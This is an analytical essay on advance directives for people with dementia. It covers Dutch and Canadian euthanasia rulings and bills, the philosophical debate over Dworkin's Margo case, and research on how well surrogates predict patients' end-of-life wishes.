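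She was the first doctor charged under the 2002 Dutch law that permits euthanasia, according to *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020). Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases* reports that prosecutors argued there were signs the patient had changed her mind. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, but a medical disciplinary body gave her a warning because it saw no room to interpret the written request. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, leading medical opinion also seemed stricter than the law, which left other doctors uncertain. The procurator general, a senior law officer, therefore took both cases to the Supreme Court to have the law clarified.

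In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision. According to the court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), a written request can take the place of a spoken one, provided it specifically asks for euthanasia if advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will. The doctor may look beyond its wording to other evidence of what she meant. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. This usually means physical suffering from another illness, but dementia alone can be enough. The doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues rather than one.

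A patient's present behavior can block her earlier request for euthanasia if it shows that her condition does not match the one she described. The court treated behavior as evidence about whether the request applies, whereas Texas law lets patients veto their directives. If a woman requested euthanasia in case dementia made her miserable, her doctor may not proceed if she is cheerful. He may perhaps proceed if she is plainly miserable, even if she pushes the needle away.

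According to a summary by the Dutch Supreme Court (2020), the judges also anticipated "irrational or unpredictable behaviour" during the procedure and said that this could be a reason to medicate the patient beforehand. Defenders of this advice can point out that people with dementia pull away from flu injections too, and that a doctor learns far more from weeks of observation than from one movement. But sedation removes the patient's last chance to show that the doctor has misread her. Secret sedation is worse, because she cannot object to what she does not know about. Buijsen considers both rulings fundamentally flawed.

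Dutch doctors very rarely act on such requests. Between 2002 and the 2019 trial, they did so for fewer than 20 people with advanced dementia. The Associated Press (2020) reports that NVVE, a Dutch group that campaigns for euthanasia, hoped the ruling would make doctors feel more supported.

### Quebec, and patients who seem happy

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) since 30 October 2024, but Canada's criminal law requires a patient to be able to consent at the time of the procedure (CityNews, *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID*, 2026). Campaigners say this rule makes people with dementia choose to die too early, while they can still consent.

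In Quebec, an advance request for medical aid in dying must describe which effects of the illness would signal that it is time to carry out the request. Laurent Boisvert, a doctor who helps patients prepare requests, most often sees them list no longer recognizing their family, needing help to eat or use the toilet, not knowing where they are, and becoming aggressive. The patient can name one or two trusted people to alert the care team when these effects appear. A doctor or specialized nurse then assesses whether she is suffering unbearably and cannot be relieved by means she would find tolerable, and a second professional must agree.

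Quebec had 3,463 registered requests on 4 October 2026, according to CityNews' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026). The health ministry could not say how many had led to an assisted death, but expected a report later that autumn to include the number. For comparison, 6,268 people in the province had an assisted death of any kind in the year to March 2025, according to Quebec's Commission sur les soins de fin de vie.

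In October 2026 the federal government introduced a bill that would let other provinces follow. The House of Commons voted 225 to 89 to send it to committee (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026), but it had not become law by late November. Alberta has already banned advance requests. Under the bill, two independent assessors would have to find that the patient is suffering intolerably. If they were unsure whether her consent still held, they would have to wait 30 days. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that someone who meets the conditions in her request but remains content would not be eligible (Western Standard, *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*).

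Doctors disagree about these patients. Catherine Ferrier, a geriatric physician in Montreal who opposes all euthanasia, doubts that anyone can validly consent years ahead, because the patient has to guess how bad an unfamiliar condition will be. Having to guess is a weakness, but if it invalidated every advance decision, it would also invalidate advance refusals of treatment, which many countries enforce. Samir Sinha, a geriatrician in Toronto, has no objection when a patient who made an advance request is now plainly suffering. He gets nervous when the patient seems happy in the state she described in her request and thought she would hate.

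Practice is much more settled for patients who are permanently unconscious, because nothing they do conflicts with what they wrote. A clear written refusal would probably have ended the disputes over Schiavo and Cruzan. Even laws as cautious as Hong Kong's and Oklahoma's let a suitably worded directive stop tube feeding.

For someone like Irene, who is conscious and content, the law varies with the place and the kind of directive. Her advance refusal of antibiotics would probably bind an English doctor, while in Texas she could cancel it with a few words. But if she had asked for euthanasia, her contentment would count against her request in the Netherlands and under the Canadian bill, because both require suffering.

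Boisvert thinks an advance request still expresses the patient's true wishes when she only "seems" happy. He says that losing what she valued is "the real suffering". This is a very broad use of the word, since a woman singing along to the radio is not suffering in any sense that an assessor could observe. His underlying claim is close to Dworkin's defense of directives, which rests on critical interests. Some philosophers reply that severe dementia may make the patient a different person, whom her earlier self had no right to bind.

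## The Margo case and the authority of the earlier self

Philosophers usually discuss contented patients like Irene through the example of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik met her while he was a medical student and described her in a medical journal in 1991. In Carter's retelling, Margo painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik had expected to think poorly of such a life, but he called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

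Ronald Dworkin added the directive in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where he asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a document, before she became ill, refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which a week of antibiotics would cure. She is not in distress, and she would swallow the pills if a nurse handed them to her.

Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow her directive and let her die. The philosopher Dan Brock would also follow the directive, because he puts respect for autonomy first. Dworkin went further and denied that autonomy and welfare conflict here, because he thought letting Margo die both respects her decision and is best for her.

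### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

The first half of the argument appears in Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). Applied to Margo, it has five premises:

1. We respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own character and convictions.
2. Only someone with a general capacity to do this has a right to autonomy.
3. Margo has lost that capacity, so her present wishes lack the authority of autonomous choices.
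4. A decision that someone made with the capacity stands unless she changed her mind while she still had it.
5. The woman with dementia is the same person as the woman who signed.

If all five are true, respect for Margo's autonomy requires her doctors to withhold the antibiotics.

Another common reason for respecting people's choices is that each of us usually knows best what is good for us, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view. He rejects it because we also respect choices that people themselves think are bad for them. A smoker may wish he did not smoke, and a patient may turn down treatment so that somebody who needs it more can have it. Dworkin's alternative, the integrity view, is that autonomy makes each of us responsible for leading a life that expresses our own values, even if some of us do this badly.

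Much of the directive's authority depends on this first premise. Dworkin concedes that under the evidentiary view, Margo's directive would have little authority, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. Under the integrity view, it has authority because she was deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led, which was up to her.

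The capacity in the second and third premises is broader than decision-making capacity, which can vary from one decision to the next. Dworkin means a patient's ability to see his decisions as part of a life organized around his convictions. A patient with mild dementia still has this ability if his choices are fairly stable and in keeping with how he used to live, but someone who demands one thing in the morning and the opposite at night does not.

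Margo fits neither description well. Her wishes are stable, since she wants to paint the same picture every day. But Dworkin adds that a patient has "perhaps" lost the capacity if her choices are radically out of line with her earlier values, and in *Life's Dominion* he says that Margo can no longer think about how to make her life as a whole more successful. On his account, she loses her right to autonomy because of this inability, not because she is confused about what she wants.

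Dworkin supports the fourth premise with two cases about a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood. In one, the accident that makes a transfusion necessary also deranges the man, and he demands the blood. His doctors are confident that he will recover his reason and be appalled if they gave it to him. Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. In the other case, the man is in his right mind but finds, when the moment comes, that he wants to live. His doctors are just as confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, but Dworkin thinks they should do as he asks. Since the man would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concludes that regret does not explain why the doctors should treat them differently. In his view, the deranged man is still bound by his refusal because he has lost the ability to revoke it.

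The two cases show that future regret is not enough to defeat a plea for treatment, but they leave open whether it is necessary. Perhaps we may overrule the deranged man only because he lacks capacity now and will later regain it and have to live with what his doctors did. To test this, we would need a patient who has lost capacity for good and will never regret anything. Margo is such a patient, but the authority of her directive is what Dworkin set out to prove.

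### Dworkin's argument from critical interests

The second half of the argument concerns what is good for Margo. It relies on Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, in how life feels, and critical interests, in having what one values come about. Other people can serve a critical interest even if its owner never knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cares about his wooden boat. After he dies, his friends can still look after the boat for his sake. But giving a doll to a grown woman who once enjoyed dolls is pointless if she would get no pleasure from it now.

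Dworkin holds that critical interests matter more because they express a person's judgment about what makes her life better as a whole. Margo can't make such judgments now, but she earlier judged that spending the last stage of her life with dementia would be an indignity. As long as she is the same person, her interest in avoiding that indignity is still hers, and her doctors can still satisfy it. Dworkin grants that her pleasure in painting is real but ranks it below that interest.

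Hershenov (2016) denies that the earlier critical interests survive Alzheimer's destruction of the brain. Dworkin can reply that the sailor's interest in his boat survives death, which is an even greater loss. That is a good reply, but the sailor's case is easier than Margo's because looking after his boat takes nothing from him. He is dead and has no other interests, while Margo's doctors can satisfy her earlier interest only by ending a life she enjoys.

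### Dresser on what matters now and what Margo could not know

The law professor Rebecca Dresser thinks a surrogate should focus on how to manage the patient's life from now on, since nothing anyone does can affect her past. Dresser considers it unfortunate if the patient's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but thinks the present patient gains nothing when a surrogate serves interests she no longer has.

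This denies Dworkin's claim that doctors can still do something for the woman who signed. His boat example makes the strictest form of this denial hard to defend, because keeping a promise to a dead friend doesn't seem pointless. Dresser may need only a weaker claim, though. She can accept that Margo's earlier interest counts for something and argue that it counts for less than months or years of happiness.

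The dispute is then about Dworkin's ranking of critical interests above experiential ones. According to Carter, Dresser objects that many people take life one day at a time, and that the line between their projects and their pleasures is fuzzy. A man who has played cards with the same friends every Thursday for 40 years may never have asked himself whether the games matter to his life as a whole or are just fun. If critical interests come only from deliberate judgments about a whole life, he has very few, but it would be strange to conclude that how others treat him matters little.

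Dresser also argues that Margo did not know what she was refusing, because before her illness she could not have known how dementia would feel or what treatments would exist by the time she had it. Dworkin could reply that this objection works only against the evidentiary view, which he has already rejected. But he says we must respect a patient's choice of death over amputation if it is the patient's "informed wish", so he too seems to think that knowledge matters. A patient facing amputation can ask people who have lost their legs what life is like without them, but nobody with severe dementia could have given Margo a comparable account.

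The strength of Dresser's point about Margo's ignorance depends on why Margo signed the directive. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, the point is strong, because she was wrong and following her directive would mean acting on a mistaken prediction. The point is weak if she thought that living without her memory or her judgment would degrade her however pleasant it felt, since learning that she would be happy would not have changed her mind.

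### Jaworska on values that survive dementia

Both of Dworkin's arguments rely on the claim that Margo can no longer judge what matters in her life. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of his reasoning but rejects this claim. Dworkin says that patients with dementia lose the capacity for autonomy and the ability to generate critical interests, but Jaworska thinks many of them keep both.

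According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's capacity for autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world, which takes memory and planning. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability and leave the first. A woman who once prized independence above everything, and refused treatment for that reason, might no longer care about independence in the middle stages of the disease. She might still care about her family but be too confused to do much about it. On Dworkin's view, her earlier self has authority because she can no longer run her own life. Jaworska thinks that she still holds the starting points of autonomous decisions, and that a surrogate should help with the rest by working out what her current values require.

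Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it in three ways. When we value something, we think we are right to value it, our sense of our own worth is tied to it, and it matters to us whether or not we experience it. Suppose a man with dementia keeps asking whether his wife has eaten. He thinks a husband ought to make sure of it, and he would be ashamed if he had let her go hungry. He also wants her to have eaten even if he will have forgotten the answer in five minutes, whereas someone who only wanted to stop feeling anxious would be just as happy with a sedative.

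Carter constructs a reply for Dworkin's defenders from Dworkin's own wording, which ties autonomy to a "genuine" preference, character or conviction. Someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug may sincerely announce new values, but we would not hold him to them the next day. Dementia also alters the mind, so the values a patient expresses may not be genuinely hers.

This reply is not very convincing for the woman who still cares about her family, because she had that value before she developed dementia, and the disease took away another value that used to compete with it. The comparison with drugs also relies on an effect that wears off, like the derangement of Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness.

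It is less clear how much Jaworska's objection helps Margo herself. Jaworska thinks Margo can still conceive of what is important to her. But painting the same picture every day and reading a novel from random pages are good evidence of enjoyment and only weak evidence of values. It would help to know whether Margo was proud of her pictures, or minded if somebody else finished one badly. The objection is most persuasive for patients like the one in Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*. She has lost much of her memory and any sense of her life as a whole, and she forms no new values, but she still cares deeply about some things for more than the experience they give her.

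### Shiffrin on the present will

For Seana Shiffrin, by contrast, a key part of autonomy's value is that people can control what happens to them through their own choices, even when those choices express no deeper conviction. An old man may want the chair by the window without being able to give a reason. If staff keep wheeling him somewhere else, they are still treating him badly, partly because his choice makes no difference. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that people with dementia keep some right to autonomy in the present, because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them.

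Dworkin's defenders can accept that this kind of control is valuable but deny that it is as important as living by one's values. When the two conflict, they would still follow the earlier self. That seems right in many small conflicts. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia reaches for a neighbor's sausage, it isn't obvious that she should be allowed to eat it. Following the earlier self seems less plausible when the patient is asking for something she needs to stay alive.

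Shiffrin's view also fits some versions of Margo's case better than others. As Dworkin describes her, Margo has not chosen whether to take antibiotics. Taking away her paints would upset her, and death will end her painting, but letting her pneumonia run its course is not quite the same as overruling her. The appeal to her will is much stronger if she asks for the antibiotics or spits them out.

Dworkin and Jaworska both set a threshold below which the earlier self has authority and above which the present self does, though they disagree about where it lies. *Remaining True to Ourselves* argues that neither perspective needs exclusive authority, and that under some conditions a person's past values can partly determine what is in her interests now. This avoids the odd result that a small further decline could transfer all authority from the present self to the earlier one. But a surrogate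 then has to weigh Margo's old horror of dementia against her present contentment, and no one has proposed how much each should count.

### Whether the woman who signed still exists

The arguments so far all assume that Margo is the same person before and after dementia. Dworkin argued elsewhere that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but admitted that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions about the rights of people who have it. He thought the directive was Margo's decision about her own life. If the woman with dementia is somebody else, the directive is an attempt to decide when another person should die.

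Dresser raised the possibility in 1986 that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists once her dementia is severe, although her body does. On the psychological continuity account of personal identity, someone goes on existing only as long as enough links of memory, character and intention connect her earlier and later stages, and severe dementia may break too many of them. If so, the directive was based on a mistake. She wanted to avoid spending the end of her life with dementia, but her life would already have ended when the dementia became severe, and nothing that happened in the nursing home after that could be an indignity to her in the way she feared.

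Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock tried to defend the directive even on this account. They argue that if Margo's successor is still a person, in the philosophers' sense of a being with certain higher mental abilities, nobody else may take charge of her affairs. If she is not, they suggest that the woman who signed has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial and needs further defense. Margo, unlike a corpse, can enjoy painting, and even people who own conscious beings, such as pets and farm animals, may not do whatever they like to them.

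David DeGrazia challenged the claim that anyone who loses personhood ceases to exist. The claim holds only if we are essentially persons, and he pointed out that its defenders had merely assumed this. Each of us was once a newborn who could not reason or plan, and few people would say that the newborn was somebody else. If we are essentially conscious minds of a simpler kind, Margo can stop being a person and still be Margo. This does not refute the psychological account, because its defenders can reply that turning from a person into a nonperson is a psychological change drastic enough to have ended the earlier Margo's existence.

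### McMahan on prudential concern

Jeff McMahan raised much the same worry while accepting that Margo survives her dementia as the same individual. He asks how much reason her earlier self had to care, for her own sake, about what would happen to her later. Philosophers call this concern for one's own past and future "prudential concern". We usually assume that it comes with identity, so I have reason to dread a pain next year simply because it will be mine. McMahan thinks it should weaken as the psychological connections between the earlier and later self weaken. On his view, a woman of 50 has strong reason to care about the pains and pleasures she will have at 51, but much less reason to care about those she will have at 85 if she has forgotten her whole life by then.

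DeGrazia replied that people can strengthen this concern by how they think of their lives. If Margo had seen her years of dementia as part of her life story, she would have had reason to care strongly about them. The encyclopedia objects that rational concern for oneself isn't optional in this way. Nobody acquires prudential concern for a stranger by making the stranger part of her life story, so it is hard to see how Margo could acquire it for her future self that way.

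If the two selves have little stake in each other, their interests conflict much as those of two separate people would. McMahan gives priority to the earlier self because she was rational and autonomous, and because her interests belong to the longest and most closely connected part of the life. He also thinks that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in living longer.

*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues against McMahan that the weak connection between the two Margos, which makes the present one's life matter less to the earlier one, also weakens the earlier one's authority over the present one. This seems a good objection to any authority based on concern for one's own future. McMahan can instead appeal to respect for the earlier life itself, which was full and unified and deserves an ending that the earlier Margo would accept. But then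 he needs to show that some happy, forgetful years at the end seriously harm a life that has already gone well.

In unpublished work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Jaworska argues that they do not. A period of dementia can do only limited damage to a successful life story, whereas the present patient's survival is at stake, and the patient has that interest in surviving now. Jaworska would therefore let it prevail even if the patient is no longer a person, and even though the earlier interest was serious. She and McMahan differ mainly about what someone who cannot look ahead loses by dying. Margo has no plans for next month, so McMahan can say that little connects her to the pleasures she would lose, while Jaworska can say that these pleasures are all she has.

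### Following authentic preferences instead

Carter would replace both autonomy and best interests with the single question of what the patient authentically prefers. The test for authenticity comes from the philosopher John Christman. A preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it when reflecting on it across a variety of circumstances. It doesn't have to fit into a coherent life story.

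Carter argues that Dworkin's ideal of integrity is either too strict or too loose. If it requires a person's values to stay consistent over a lifetime, ordinary growth violates it. At 18, Carter sang in a band and believed that life would be incomplete without a chance at a musical career, but gave up that belief after noticing how bad the music was. White supremacists who give up their ideology when they see the evidence lose nothing worth having. If Dworkin instead loosened the ideal to count any change that a person can trace as part of her story, Margo's dementia would be one more such change and would give no reason to set aside what she wants now.

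Margo cannot reflect on her own preferences, so her surrogate must do it for her and decide which Margo to imagine. (The same choice arises in formal models of changing preferences.) The Margo who signed the directive would reject her present contentment. Carter instead imagines the present Margo with the ability to reflect, and thinks this Margo would keep her contentment and reject the directive. The earlier Margo did not know how living with dementia feels, which is the most relevant information, and she cannot return.

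As with Ray, if Margo could reflect, her old concerns might return. Carter admits that this is conceivable but considers it irrelevant, because Margo does not have those concerns now and never will. This makes the test easier to use but somewhat weakens its rationale. If a surrogate must leave out any new concerns that reflection would bring, the imagined reflection adds very little, and the surrogate is mostly observing what Margo is like.

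Carter treats temporary conditions differently. An alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it, whatever he says. When he craves a drink, she can refuse him, because he will probably disown the craving once it passes. Likewise, doctors should not give the deranged Jehovah's Witness blood because of a single delirious plea, though the case would be different if he had already doubted his faith.

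Suppose that the Witness's derangement is permanent, and that he calmly asks for the blood day after day. Carter's reasoning about Margo implies that doctors should give it to him, while Dworkin's implies that they should not. Carter can point out that the man will never recover and be horrified by what the doctors did. A devout Witness would answer that God forbids the transfusion whether or not he recovers.

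Carter would keep directives but make them open to challenge. Suppose Margo had also signed an order against CPR, both because she did not want to prolong a life with dementia and because she did not want a violent procedure that rarely works on frail people. Her happiness undermines the first reason but not the second, so the order should stand. Similarly, if a patient refused an operation because it would probably leave her incontinent, her surrogate should assume she would still mind, unless she has since had accidents that did not seem to bother her.

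This works only if people write down their reasons, and Carter wants advance care planning to include a discussion of them. That is sensible whichever theory is right, because Dresser's objection about ignorance also depends on why someone signed.

A directive also protects patients from the arbitrary will of whoever decides for them, and Carter values this protection. But a surrogate who may set the directive aside as inauthentic has considerable room to follow her own will. Carter limits this by requiring her to consider all the evidence and choose as a reasonable person with the patient's preferences would. Carter accepts that two people who do this carefully may still disagree.

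### The views on four cases

Cases with different facts from Margo's show that the views differ in more than whether they side with the earlier or the present self. In the first three cases below, the patient's directive refuses treatment. The fourth is a variation on the case of Ray, who pulls out his dialysis needles. In this version, he once signed a directive demanding every treatment that could keep him alive, however much he suffered. Few of these philosophers discussed all four cases, so several entries are inferences from their premises.

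| | Permanently unconscious | Contented Margo | Margo pushes the needle away | Ray suffers, but demanded life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Treat |
| Dresser | No present interest either way | Treat | Treat, unless forcing her does more harm than good | Stop |
| Jaworska | Withhold | Treat | Depends on whether she is acting on a value or is only frightened | Stop, unless he still values holding on |
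| Shiffrin | Withhold | Treat | Withhold | Stop |
| Buchanan and Brock, if the patient is a new individual and not a person | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Treat, unless the property right has limits |
| McMahan | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Unclear, because severe suffering is not a slight interest |
| Carter | Withhold | Treat | Treat if the fear is passing, withhold if the refusal is settled | Stop if he is settled against it |

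Nearly every view supports following the unconscious patient's directive. Dresser's view gives the surrogate no reason to either follow or resist it.

When Margo pushes the needle away, both her earlier and present selves refuse treatment, but people still disagree about what to do because some of those who side with the present Margo care about her interests and others care about her will. On Dresser's view, many more months of painting outweigh a moment of fear, so a surrogate might have to treat Margo although she has refused twice. Shiffrin's view gives weight to the refusal itself. Dworkin would withhold the treatment whether Margo pushed the needle away or begged for it, since he holds that her earlier decision stands even if it contradicts what she wants now. A surrogate who does give weight to the push still has to decide what it meant, as with the Dutch patient who moved to get up.

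Ray's directive is a useful test of Dworkin's view because the same premises lead to a much less comfortable result. Ray judged, while he was still able to, that giving up would betray what he stood for. If his earlier judgment has authority over his present wishes, staff should keep putting the needles in while he fights them.

Dworkin's defenders might say that a directive can bind doctors when it refuses treatment but not when it demands it. That is broadly true of the law, but the legal rule concerns what doctors owe their patients. It does not explain why Ray's earlier self should have less authority over his present self than Margo's has over hers. The defenders might instead point out that staff would have to hold Ray down several times a week to follow his directive, whereas nobody has to touch Margo to follow hers. This difference is real, but it matters largely because of how the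 restraint feels to Ray, which is an experiential interest. If his terror can outweigh his earlier values, Dworkin's defenders need to explain why Margo's happiness could not outweigh hers. They could say that terror matters much more than a pleasant afternoon of painting, but Margo has a great many such afternoons ahead of her, and together they might still outweigh her earlier values.

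## How well surrogates and directives work in practice

In the debate over Margo, everyone knows what she wanted before she became ill, because Dworkin assumed she had made a clear directive. Doctors usually know less. They ask a husband or a daughter what the patient would have chosen, or they find a form she signed years ago with some other illness in mind. Researchers have spent decades testing how reliable this information is.

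### How often surrogates are right

Most of the studies use the same method. Suppose researchers had met Irene and her son while she was still well. They would have given each of them, separately, a vignette, a short description of an imaginary situation. In one, a major stroke has left Irene in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. Irene says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, her son guesses her answer, and the researchers check whether the two match.

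*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 vignettes and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, and those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin. A follow-up, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), notes that more than 90 percent of the vignettes involved treatment the patient needed to stay alive. Most of the wrong answers would therefore have meant letting someone die who wanted treatment, or treating someone who did not want it. Several studies found that doctors predict patients' choices even less accurately than relatives do.

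Accuracy varies widely around the average. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gathered studies that included a vignette about dementia or confusion, and found that surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71. In one of these studies, by Bravo and colleagues, 235 surrogates were right 71 percent of the time about severe dementia but only 36 percent of the time about a stroke. In another, with 249 married couples, wives correctly predicted their husbands' wishes about Alzheimer's disease 70 percent of the time, and husbands correctly predicted their wives' 59 percent of the time. Some of the variation comes from the questionnaires, because a surrogate who has to choose between "yes" and "no" will be right more often than one who has to pick the exact point on a five-point scale.

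### Better than a coin, no better than a rule

Surrogates do better than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Some writers claim that surrogates do no better than chance, but that is false if chance means a coin toss.

The claim may come from a statistic called kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what we would expect if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as they actually did:

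κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer. The surrogates were right 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of each group said "yes", and random answers at that rate would agree 95.1 percent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), which left surrogates little room to do better than chance. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.18.

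A low kappa can therefore occur alongside very high accuracy. The low kappa still matters, because the surrogates identified only one of the five patients, out of 200, who would have refused the drug. On another question in the same study, about joining an unfamiliar type of clinical trial, half the surrogates said "yes" and kappa was −0.02, so there their predictions were no better than chance.

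A tougher comparison than the coin is a stranger who knows what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule from American opinion research. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that she will end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she does not. Many vignettes gave no percentages, so the researchers applied the rule according to whether the outlook sounded good or bad. On the vignettes where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. (Surrogates did better here than in the 2006 review, probably because these vignettes were easier.)

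This result is more damaging than the claim about chance. Surrogates have often known the patient for 40 years, yet on average they predicted her wishes no better than a rule that considers only her prognosis. But surrogates and the rule can be wrong about different patients even when their scores are equal. Suppose 78 of 100 patients in a coma would refuse treatment. The rule predicts that all 100 would refuse, so it is wrong about the other 22. Surrogates would get the same score if they were right about 11 of those 22 and wrong about 11 of the 78. A surrogate might therefore recognize a patient's unusual wishes, which the rule would always miss.

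### What the vignettes cannot measure

Shalowitz and colleagues would have preferred to compare surrogates' decisions with what patients want at the time they are incapacitated. Nobody can find that out, so researchers ask patients in advance about situations they have never been in. But a patient's answer to a vignette is only her prediction of what she would choose in that situation, and she can be wrong, as a surrogate can.

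Suppose that Ray, years before his dementia, told researchers that he would refuse an operation that left him in a wheelchair. His wife predicted that he would accept it, because she had watched him complain about every setback and then get used to it. The researchers would have recorded her answer as a mistake because it differed from his, even though he might have asked for the operation if he had actually needed it. If she had also said that he would refuse, they would have recorded her answer as correct, even if she and Ray were both wrong about what he would choose.

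The 68 percent figure therefore measures how well surrogates predict what patients say about hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that it is too high for real cases, because frightened surrogates may struggle to follow the medical facts or think clearly. Ray's wife shows how it could also be too low. We can't tell which error is larger, because nobody can observe what the patient would have chosen.

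Researchers could ask patients who recover whether their surrogates chose correctly, but hindsight may affect the answers. A woman who survives a month on a ventilator after her husband agreed to it knows that the treatment worked, and she might have chosen differently when the odds were poor. People with severe dementia do not recover, so researchers cannot ask them afterward. Broström and colleagues' objection to substituted judgment implies that even with a perfect test, researchers would have to specify which version of the patient they were asking about.

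The problem is less serious if the standard means that surrogates should follow the patient's earlier self, informed about her illness but otherwise as she was. Asking a patient about a detailed vignette comes fairly close to asking that informed self. Her answer is much weaker evidence of what she would choose after living with the illness for some time.

### Why surrogates get it wrong

Many surrogates assume that the patient wants what they themselves would want, which psychologists call projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants' predictions were close to the decisions they made for themselves. In a later study by the same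 team, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, participants said that decisions for their partners should respect the partners' wishes, but they could not entirely set aside their own wishes.

Projection can be reasonable. Couples often share a religion, a doctor and decades of conversation, so a wife's own wishes are evidence about her husband's, but she can go wrong by giving them too much weight. Bravo's team found that surrogates were more likely to be wrong when they rated the quality of life in an imagined illness differently from the patient. A wife who thinks life after a stroke would be tolerable may find it hard to imagine that her husband would rather die.

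Other surrogates try to do what is best for the patient instead of predicting the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they had no use for a tool that predicts preferences because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

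These surrogates are using the wrong standard, at least where the law tells them to choose as the patient would have chosen, but it is misleading to call them inaccurate. If a daughter knows that her father would have refused antibiotics and agrees to them anyway because he is happy, she has predicted his choice correctly and decided not to follow it. Better information about what he wanted would not change her decision. The vignette studies mostly avoid this confusion by asking for a prediction, so they may be weak evidence of how often real surrogates do what the patient would have wanted.

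Surrogates also tend to be overconfident, and those who are confident but mistaken have little reason to ask what the patient wants. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over who had partners. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes "rather" or "very" well, but the share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 percent depending on the question. Confidence was still some guide to accuracy, since people who thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than people who admitted they did not.

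### Dementia counts against treatment

On 7 October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* published a survey by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues of 5,965 people, about a third of whom were caregivers for an adult. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), each person considered two vignettes about an 85-year-old in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. The patient was unconscious and had already depended on others for care, but had dementia in only one of the vignettes. The researchers randomly varied other details, including the treatment, the surrogate's relationship to the patient and whether there was an advance directive.

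They then asked what the surrogate should do. HealthDay (2026) gives the share of patients for whom people recommended life-sustaining treatment:

| The patient's directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Asks for life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Asks for comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

People did take notice of a directive that asked for treatment. It raised support for treatment by about 25 percentage points for patients with dementia and 27 for the others. But support for treating a patient with dementia started so low that, even after reading her request, most people would have overruled it. The gap between the two kinds of patient who had asked for treatment was about 25 points. (Psychiatric News puts it at 18.6, which is closer to the gap across all the vignettes, where people recommended treatment for 21.5 percent of patients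 with dementia and 39.8 percent of the others.)

By contrast, people rarely recommended overriding directives that asked only for comfort care. The law also gives refusals more force than requests, but this does not justify a surrogate who applies substituted judgment in giving requests less weight. If the patient asked for treatment, her request is the best evidence of what she would choose, regardless of what a doctor would be willing to provide.

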